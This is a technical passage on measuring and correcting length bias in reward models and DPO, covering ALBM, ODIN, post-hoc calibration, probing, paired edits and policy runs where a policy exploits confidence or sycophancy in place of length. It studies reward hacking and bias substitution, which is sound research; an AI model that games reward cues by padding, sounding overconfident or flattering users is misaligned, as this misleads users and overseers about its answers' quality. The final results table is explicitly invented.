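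Bu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on WebGPT and used them in PPO. They compared ALBM with ODIN and with training on length-balanced data. The last column shows each policy's win rate against the policy trained on the ordinary reward, as judged by GPT-4o, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | Correlation with length | Mean response length after PPO | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
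|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 | 125 | 40% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 | 206 | 48.5% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 | 228 | 54.5% |

ALBM was the most accurate and almost removed the correlation. The accuracies imply that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, ODIN in 48% and ALBM in 60%. Labellers chose the longer response in a little under 60%, so ALBM, like FiMi-RM, reproduced their overall rate, including any bias in it.

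ODIN lost more than four points of accuracy here, compared with less than one in its developers' test on OpenAssistant. Bu and colleagues also tested ALBM on two other datasets and with two other base models, and it was more accurate than ODIN in all four tests. It was 1.7 points more accurate than the ordinary reward model on rm-static, but less accurate by 1.7 points on Stack, 1.2 with Llama 3 and 0.3 with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. ALBM's advantage is therefore clearer over other debiasing methods than over the ordinary reward model.

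The policy result is also tentative. GPT-4o preferred ALBM's policy in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 28%, which gives ALBM a 54.5% win rate if ties count as half. Bu and colleagues don't state the number of prompts, but the percentages are consistent with 100. With that many, the margin of error on the win rate is about eight points, so the two policies may be equally good. A bias toward longer responses can't explain ALBM's lead, because its responses were shorter than the ordinary policy's.

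Bu and colleagues split the data by outcome, calling a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer response had won and "length-neutral" if the shorter one had. They also apply these labels to prompts, describing a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old as length-sensitive and a factual question about garlic as length-neutral. However, the groups in the experiment don't show whether the prompt called for detail.

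In a more direct test of the prompt's role, Bu and colleagues took questions from four Reddit communities, including ones for academics, bakers and people seeking legal advice. They lengthened the preferred response and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. With ALBM, the change varied between communities roughly in line with the correlation between length and human ratings. Length had a weaker effect on ODIN and a consistently stronger one on the ordinary model.

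Even a good prompt analyser sets only how fast the reward changes with length. The correlation term pushes l to rise steadily with length, so if p is positive when the prompt requests a 500-word essay, an 800-word essay gets a higher reward than a 500-word one of the same quality. To reward matching the requested length, the length term would have to peak at 500 words, which ALBM's does not naturally do.

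### Length-regularised DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to strip of its length term. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, nevertheless arrive at the same structure. They start from the usual RLHF objective and subtract a penalty of α for each token:

(average r(x, y) − α · |y|) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward behind the human labels, including any preference for length, and |y| is the number of tokens. The optimal policy is

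π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − α · |y|) / β)

Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + α · |y| + a term that depends only on the prompt

The length term changes sign when it moves to the other side of the equation. Substituting r into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the prompt term and leaves

−log σ(Δm + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

where Δm is the difference between the two responses' values of β · log(π / π₀), known as the policy's implicit reward. The penalty in the objective thus becomes a bonus in the loss, and Park and colleagues print it with a plus sign. The bonus reduces the influence of pairs that the longer response won. A minus sign would do the opposite and train the policy to write longer responses.

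This method is a product of experts in which the policy is the main model and the fixed score α · |y| is the bias-only model. The length term appears only in the loss, so there is no bias-only model to remove after training. The policy is already the KL-regularised optimum for its own implicit reward, so any overcorrection appears directly in its responses.

Park and colleagues set α by hand, so unlike the fitted 0.88, it doesn't absorb quality that correlates with length, but it may still be wrong. With α = 0.01, being 100 tokens longer is enough to give a response a 73% probability of winning. If the labellers' true bias were only 0.002 per token, the policy would learn a penalty of 0.008 per token. At β = 0.1, that penalty would reduce the odds of an equally good answer with 50 more tokens to about 2% of their reference value.

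*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses the same idea with an explicit reward model. It splits the reward into a quality term and a linear length term, and adds the length term to the reward model's loss so that the network mainly learns quality.

Park and colleagues tested their loss with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 versus 35.2 for summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Adding the length term kept answers close to the starting model's length.

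At the same β, the length term made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4 win rates. But policies trained with the length term and a low β, whose answers were about as long as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. They also had a higher KL divergence from the starting model, so the length term had allowed them to change more in ways other than length, which a stronger KL penalty would have prevented.

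In a longer dialogue run, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers in the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked then. The regularised policy kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, about half the response length and less than 40% of the divergence.

The correction worked less well on the policies' own answers. Within the training data, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and a strong α made the correlation negative. On generated answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward. Park and colleagues attribute this to bias outside the training distribution, but part of it may come from how the reward is calculated. The implicit reward sums log(π / π₀) over the tokens of an answer, and each token's term averages zero or more when the text is sampled from the policy. Longer answers therefore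 tend to get a higher total even if the policy does not favour longer answers.

A fixed length term may also become outdated when developers alternate between generating new pairs and training on them. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a length penalty and length-regularised DPO in this setting and found that both shortened responses only to a limited extent, and less than the paper's own method did.

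### The cue remains in the network

Discarding the bias-only model's output does not remove information about length from the main model's internal features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that debiasing can even make a cue easier to extract from a model's internal features.

They trained BERT on sentence pairs with several debiasing methods, including the product of experts, then removed the classification layer and froze the rest. On the frozen features they trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts whether the cue is present. For word overlap, the probe predicted whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. They scored it by accuracy and by compression, which compares the number of bits needed to transmit the answers by guessing to the number needed when using the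 probe. Higher compression means the cue is easier to extract.

| Training on MNLI | Compression | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy where word overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Product of experts, small BERT, two-stage | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, small BERT, joint | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |

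The product of experts made BERT's predictions much less dependent on word overlap but also made word overlap easier to extract. The same pattern appeared when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4. Across three datasets and three cues, six of the seven correlations they measured between robustness and extractability were positive, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so its exact size means little.

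One exception was negation on MNLI, where the correlation was −0.26 because some methods made the cue more extractable without making the predictions more robust. Another was SNLI, an older sentence-pair dataset, where two other debiasing methods improved robustness while making word overlap harder to extract. The product of experts raised compression there only from 4.6 to about 5, within the variation between training runs.

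The worked example suggests one reason for the pattern, although Mendelson and Belinkov did not test it. A main model that learns Q − 0.38L must compute L to subtract it. Training with a bias-only model can therefore push the network to represent the cue accurately, even when developers want the final score not to depend on it.

A probe can read a cue from a reward model's features even when the cue doesn't bias the score. In most reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, w · h. Suppose h contains one feature for quality and another, unrelated one for length. If their weights are 1 and 0, a probe could read the length perfectly, but the score would not depend on it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. A reward model needs some information about length to judge whether a response has kept to a requested word limit.

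*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* relies on the fact that a preference computed from the features can't contain more information about length than the features do. If the features contained none, the reward model's preferences would be independent of length. DIR therefore works on the features, although a score can be unbiased even when the features contain information about length.

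The length information left in the network matters most if developers reuse the network. If they attach a new output layer or continue training on labels that favour long answers, the network may quickly relearn the preference because it already represents length clearly. Mendelson and Belinkov studied sentence-pair classifiers, so this risk remains untested for reward models trained with a product of experts.

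Developers can remove a direction from the features as a separate step. Fein and colleagues average the last-layer features of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction d for verbosity. They then replace h with h − (d · h) d, which changes a linear score by

−(w · d)(d · h)

If w · d is zero, the score did not use that direction, and the projection does not change the score. The projection can correct a bias of either sign. It reduced the older DeBERTa model's preference for verbose answers and newer reward models' penalty on verbosity. It needs no retraining, so developers could apply it to a main model after dropping the bias-only one.

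## Checking whether the bias has gone, moved or been overcorrected

A main model that no longer rewards length can still produce a worse policy than the ordinary reward model would. Training may have removed the reward for quality along with the reward for length, or the policy may exploit another cue instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. Developers can start with checks on existing responses, which take little compute, and finish by optimising a policy against the main model. Later checks can catch failures that earlier ones miss.

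### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The easiest check is to measure the correlation between score and length. The correlation within each prompt matters more than the one pooled across prompts, because a policy chooses only among responses to the same prompt. Tests of one published correction found that the two can differ widely.

That correction comes from Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. They treat a trained reward model's score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

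r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length)

The method estimates the bias b at a given length by fitting a weighted straight line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving outliers less weight. It then subtracts the estimate from each score. The estimate is in effect a bias-only model fitted to reward scores. The method needs no labels or retraining and processes 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on one processor. It assumes that longer responses are, on average, no better or worse than shorter ones, so it also removes any real difference in quality that correlates with length.

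Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the average score on RewardBench by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when Huang and colleagues applied a fixed length penalty first. The penalty alone added 2.18. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. When they used calibrated scores to choose preference pairs for DPO, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval rose by 7 to 10 points in all four combinations of policy and reward model. In one case the win rate was 41.8% with the original scores, 50.0% with the length penalty and 51.4% with calibration.

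Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method on the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had examined. A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt average also rose on GSM8K mathematics problems, from 0.076 to 0.096.

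In the table, arrows run from the original scores to the calibrated ones. The win rate compares the two sets of picks, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Length-controlled win rate | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Accuracy of picks, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
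| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

For the four newer models, the correlation ended further from zero in seven of eight cases. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model ignores length within each prompt but gives higher scores on prompts that call for detail:

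| | Brief, 100 words | Brief, 200 words | Detailed, 300 words | Detailed, 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Score after subtracting the pooled line | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The pooled correlation is 0.89, and the best-fit straight line rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting this line brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it also lowers the score by 0.8 for every extra 100 words on every prompt. The model had no length bias between responses to the same prompt, which is where it mattered, so the correction has created a length penalty there. On GSM8K the opposite may have happened. If harder problems need longer solutions and receive lower scores, subtracting the pooled trend rewards length within each problem. The re-test did not include a check of this explanation.

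The effects on the selected responses were mostly small, apart from the 3.6-point loss of accuracy for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Huang and colleagues reported DPO gains, which also depend on choices within a prompt, but they used 2024 reward models with strong length bias. Calibration also reduced the within-prompt correlation of DeBERTa, the oldest and most biased model in the re-test. A pooled correction therefore seems to help when the bias within prompts is strong, but it can introduce bias when there was little before.

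Reward can depend nonlinearly on length even when their within-prompt correlation is zero, and a positive correlation may reflect a justified preference for complete answers. The correlation also doesn't show whether the reward model has become better at judging quality.

### Accuracy by which response is longer

Overall accuracy on held-out labels should fall slightly when the bias is removed, because the labels contain the labellers' length bias and a reward model that shares it predicts them better. Suppose the two responses are equally good in 20% of pairs, and labellers prefer the longer one in 62% of those. An ordinary reward model picks the longer response and matches the label 62% of the time. An unbiased one matches it 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is about 2.4 points lower even though its reward is better. A main model with a slight length penalty picks the shorter response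 and matches the label 38% of the time, which puts its overall accuracy about 4.8 points below the ordinary model's. A fall in accuracy can therefore result from either removing the bias or overcorrecting it.

Splitting accuracy by whether labellers preferred the longer or the shorter response shows the direction of the change. ODIN and FiMi-RM, for example, both lost accuracy where the longer response had won and gained it where the shorter one had. A reward for quality alone can be more accurate on one group than the other, so equal accuracy isn't the right target. In the earlier worked example, where the better response is longer in 75% of pairs, such a reward would agree with the labels in 87% of pairs that the longer response won and 53% of pairs that the shorter one won. The ordinary and overcorrected rewards in that example rank every pair the same way, so they would have the same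 split.

A gain on pairs that the shorter response won is also weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting length from almost any score tends to produce one. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied this problem in scorers that rate how well a sentence answers a question. They predicted each score from surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, and subtracted the prediction. They also trained a model to predict the relevance labels from surface features alone. The examples this model got wrong correspond to pairs that the shorter response won.

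The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The last column shows how near the top the first correct sentence ranks for each question, where 1 is best.

| Dataset | AUC where surface features mislead | AUC, all examples | Ranking within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.706 → 0.882 | 0.932 → 0.836 | 0.876 → 0.824 |
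| WikiQA | 0.622 → 0.802 | 0.864 → 0.811 | 0.789 → 0.688 |
| TriviaQA | 0.473 → 0.621 | 0.706 → 0.636 | 0.696 → 0.646 |
| DuoRC | 0.807 → 0.863 | 0.951 → 0.867 | 0.857 → 0.810 |

The corrected scores agreed better with the labels on examples where surface features mislead. For SQuAD, Weon and Kang fixed the whole procedure before computing any scores, and most of the gain remained when they evaluated it with labels from different annotators, so the gain is real. But the corrected scores agreed less well with the labels overall and were worse at ranking sentences for the same question, so the gain doesn't mean that the corrected scores are better.

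In a simulation, subtracting the surface feature from a score that did not directly depend on it still raised the AUC on the misleading examples from 0.903 to 0.987, but lowered the overall AUC from 0.973 to 0.748. Subtraction helped on the misleading examples because the feature, by definition, pointed the wrong way there. Since the feature correlated with quality, subtracting it removed valid information from the other examples.

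The same thing can happen with text. Weon and Kang tested three language-model judges that could tell correct code from buggy code and showed no measurable preference for comments. They chose test samples in which correct code was increasingly likely to have comments. When all the correct samples and none of the buggy ones had comments, subtracting the format features lowered the judges' success rate in paired comparisons by 27 to 33 percentage points. Weon and Kang set no limit on an acceptable fall in accuracy, because the right limit depends on how much of the cue reflects quality, which cannot be learned from observational data.

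### Paired edits that change only the cue

Developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by editing responses to change the cue while keeping quality fixed, then comparing the scores before and after. For example, Fein and colleagues compared concise and verbose mathematics answers. DeBERTa scored the correct answer above an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 83.7% of the time when it was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so 81.2% and 56.2% of the time, respectively, so it penalised verbosity.

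Removing the verbosity direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B's features raised the model's accuracy on the verbose answers to 75.5% and left its accuracy on the concise answers at about 82%. It also increased the model's pooled correlation with length on RewardBench2 from 0.37 to 0.44. Someone who checked only the pooled correlation would have concluded that the bias had grown, but the intervention had mostly corrected a penalty on long answers.

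Paired edits can also reveal other cues that a policy might exploit once length no longer raises the reward. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, and the five reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. They also added a user's incorrect suggestion to questions that a reward model could otherwise answer. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Running these tests on the ordinary and the main model would show whether debiasing had strengthened the bias against hedged answers or the bias towards the user's suggestion.

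The test is especially clean with code, because running a program shows whether it works. Weon and Kang took 353 short programming problems and prepared a correct and a buggy solution to each, both with and without added comments. They ran every version to confirm that the comments had not changed its behaviour, then scored all four versions with a public reward model. As before, they subtracted the part of the score that format features could predict.

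| | Original score | After subtracting format features |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers correct code when only the buggy code has comments | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| Prefers correct code when only the correct code has comments | 61.5% | 55.0% |
| Effect of comments on the score: correct / buggy code | +0.083 / +0.154 | −0.041 / +0.035 |
| Correct minus buggy: without / with comments | 0.158 / 0.087 | 0.160 / 0.084 |

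The gap between the first two rows narrowed from 0.108 to 0.037, and the score's sensitivity to correctness barely changed. The reward model treated the two formats more equally after the correction, but its average accuracy across the two rows rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The correction preserved the correctness signal because comments were, by design, equally common in correct and buggy code. In ordinary preference data, length is rarely balanced in this way between good and bad responses.

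Subtracting length alone did not close the gap. The reward model scored code higher when it had descriptive docstrings but lower when it had a single bare comment, although both additions make the code longer. With the length-only correction, the effect of docstrings grew from about 0.08 to 0.62 on correct code and from 0.15 to 0.68 on buggy code. The fitted length trend must have been negative, so subtracting it raised the scores of longer code. More flexible length curves failed too. A bias-only model that uses only length could go wrong in the same way if labellers like some kinds of extra text and dislike others.

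On three new styles of edit, the broader correction overshot once, reduced the effect once and increased it once. A paired-edit test therefore covers only the edits that developers try. Padding written by a language model may also differ from the padding that a policy discovers, and a rewrite meant to change only length can introduce errors or change the tone.

### What a fixed test set cannot settle

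All the checks so far use responses that exist before policy optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a fixed set can always separate success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the set includes the true quality of every response. They hold the test set, the reward model, the correction and β constant and change only the reference policy. The scores on the test set stay the same, but the outcome of training changes.

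A simplified version uses the Gaussian setting described earlier. If a correction removes a length bonus of a per token, the average of any other feature of the optimal policy's responses changes by

−a × (covariance of the feature with length) / β

The covariance comes from the reference policy's responses. With the earlier figures of 0.1 per 100 tokens, a β of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, mean length falls by 12.5 tokens whatever the other features are. The table shows the changes in quality and stated confidence for four reference policies, in standard deviations of each feature.

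| Correlation of length with quality / confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 / 0 | +0.10 | 0 | Success |
| −0.4 / −0.4 | +0.10 | +0.10 | Improvement, but with a new bias |
| +0.4 / −0.4 | −0.10 | +0.10 | Substitution |
| +0.4 / 0 | −0.10 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Shortening a policy's longer answers helps if they are padded and error-prone, but if they contain more caveats and useful steps, shortening them makes the answers sound more confident even though they are worse.

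The proof shows that a fixed test set cannot guarantee the outcome, but such a set can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well a reward model would guide a policy, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO.

A second theorem states that measuring the change in true quality and in every unwanted feature, between policies trained with and without the correction, is sufficient to distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those changes define the outcomes. In practice, developers have only approximate measures of quality and an incomplete list of unwanted features, so even a clean result shows only that no bias has moved to the features on the list.

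### Best-of-N selection and short policy runs

Testing what a policy would do takes less compute with best-of-N selection than with a short PPO or GRPO run. The reference model generates, say, 64 responses to each prompt, and developers compare the main model's top choices with those of the ordinary reward model. Because the result depends only on rankings, this test misses changes in the scale of the reward. It also misses exploits that the reference model would almost never generate. A short PPO or GRPO run can reveal both, but its results vary between random seeds.

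Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with correctness. Confidence is included because language models tend to hedge and elaborate when unsure, so pressure to be brief can remove the hedges. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, can also be related to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for differences between models and prompts. When the models instead gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, it had no reliable association with length.

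Their policy run shows why several measures are necessary. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. Each column except the first shows the average over four random seeds.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
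| Accuracy on TriviaQA (free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers that turn wrong after a user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. With the stronger penalty, the policy also answered fewer trivia questions correctly and expressed more confidence in its answers. Developers who tracked only length and MMLU would have called the run a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

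Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which the policy exploits confidence instead of length. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence comes from the drop in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The run also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

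This experiment tested a length penalty, not a bias-only model. The penalty was severe for the size of the problem, since training without it had added only 12 tokens, and the stronger penalty pushed responses well below their original length. A main model that has learned to penalise length could have a similar effect, but nobody appears to have tested this with a product of experts.

### What published methods report

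Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and concluded that none reports enough to certify success. Five contain a setting in which a measure of true quality fell, in two cases according to their own re-test. Twelve report better policies but don't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The other thirteen don't isolate or measure the effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measures the trained policy's confidence.

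Their appendix puts Shen and colleagues' product of experts and ODIN in the group of twelve, under the heading "Closest to R0, but not certified", where R0 means successful mitigation. Shen and colleagues' experiment did not measure other biases. ODIN's policies scored higher than ordinary ones at the same length, but those scores came from comparisons with the starting model. The only direct comparison was with a length penalty, and ODIN's developers used only one starting policy.

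Two later studies tried to reproduce ODIN's advantage over ordinary training and found none, but neither is conclusive. Bu and colleagues compared policies at the same training step rather than at the same length. Kim and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN and 19.0% for the ordinary reward. Their ODIN policy also scored below the model it was trained from, which had a win rate of 17.0%, so that training run may have failed.

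A method that doesn't meet the demanding standard for certification hasn't necessarily failed. Most of the shortcomings found in the review were missing measurements, which developers could often have made on the policies they had already trained.

### Reading a results table

The following results are invented. A developer trains an ordinary reward model and three main models, A, B and C, each with a different bias-only model. The labellers preferred the longer response in 60% of the test pairs. The policy runs all start from the same policy, whose responses average 200 tokens. It answers 56% of 1,000 free-form questions correctly and states an average confidence of 78%.

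| Check | Ordinary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation with length | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Within-prompt correlation with length | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.0% | 68.8% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy, longer response preferred | 84% | 76% | 75% | 62% |
| Accuracy, shorter response preferred | 49% | 58% | 59% | 74% |
| Prefers a padded copy to the original | 71% | 52% | 51% | 24% |
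| Policy: mean response length, in tokens | 290 | 215 | 212 | 150 |
| Policy: free-form accuracy | 56% | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| Policy: mean stated confidence | 79% | 78% | 87% | 79% |
| Policy: correct answers dropped after a user objects | 41% | 40% | 42% | 41% |

C has the best pooled correlation, but its other results together suggest overcorrection. Its within-prompt correlation is negative, and it scores the original above a padded copy 76% of the time. That alone would not count against C, because preferring the original is reasonable when the padding adds nothing. But C's policy also writes much shorter responses than the starting policy and answers fewer questions correctly, while the other tracked features do not change.

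The developer can then retrain C three times, multiplying the bias-only score difference by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This adapts a test that Lamparth and colleagues propose for corrections that subtract a cue. If one of these versions produces a more accurate policy than the ordinary reward model does, the original correction was too strong. If none does, length probably carried information about quality that this method can't separate from the bias.

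A and B look almost the same before the policy run. Both lost a little over one point of overall accuracy, which is unsurprising with biased labels, and both are close to neutral about padding. But B's policy is 7 points less accurate and 8 points more confident than the ordinary one, which suggests substitution. The developer should compare B's scores for the same answers with and without a hedge. If B penalises hedges heavily, adding hedging to the bias-only model's features may help, but the developer would need to repeat the policy run in case the bias moves again.

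A has the best results, but its 2-point gain in accuracy over the ordinary policy is within the margin of error of about 4 points for 1,000 questions. The evidence so far supports only the finding that A removed most of the added length without measurable harm to correctness, confidence or sycophancy. Before relying on A, the developer should repeat the run with several random seeds and with a starting policy from a different model family.
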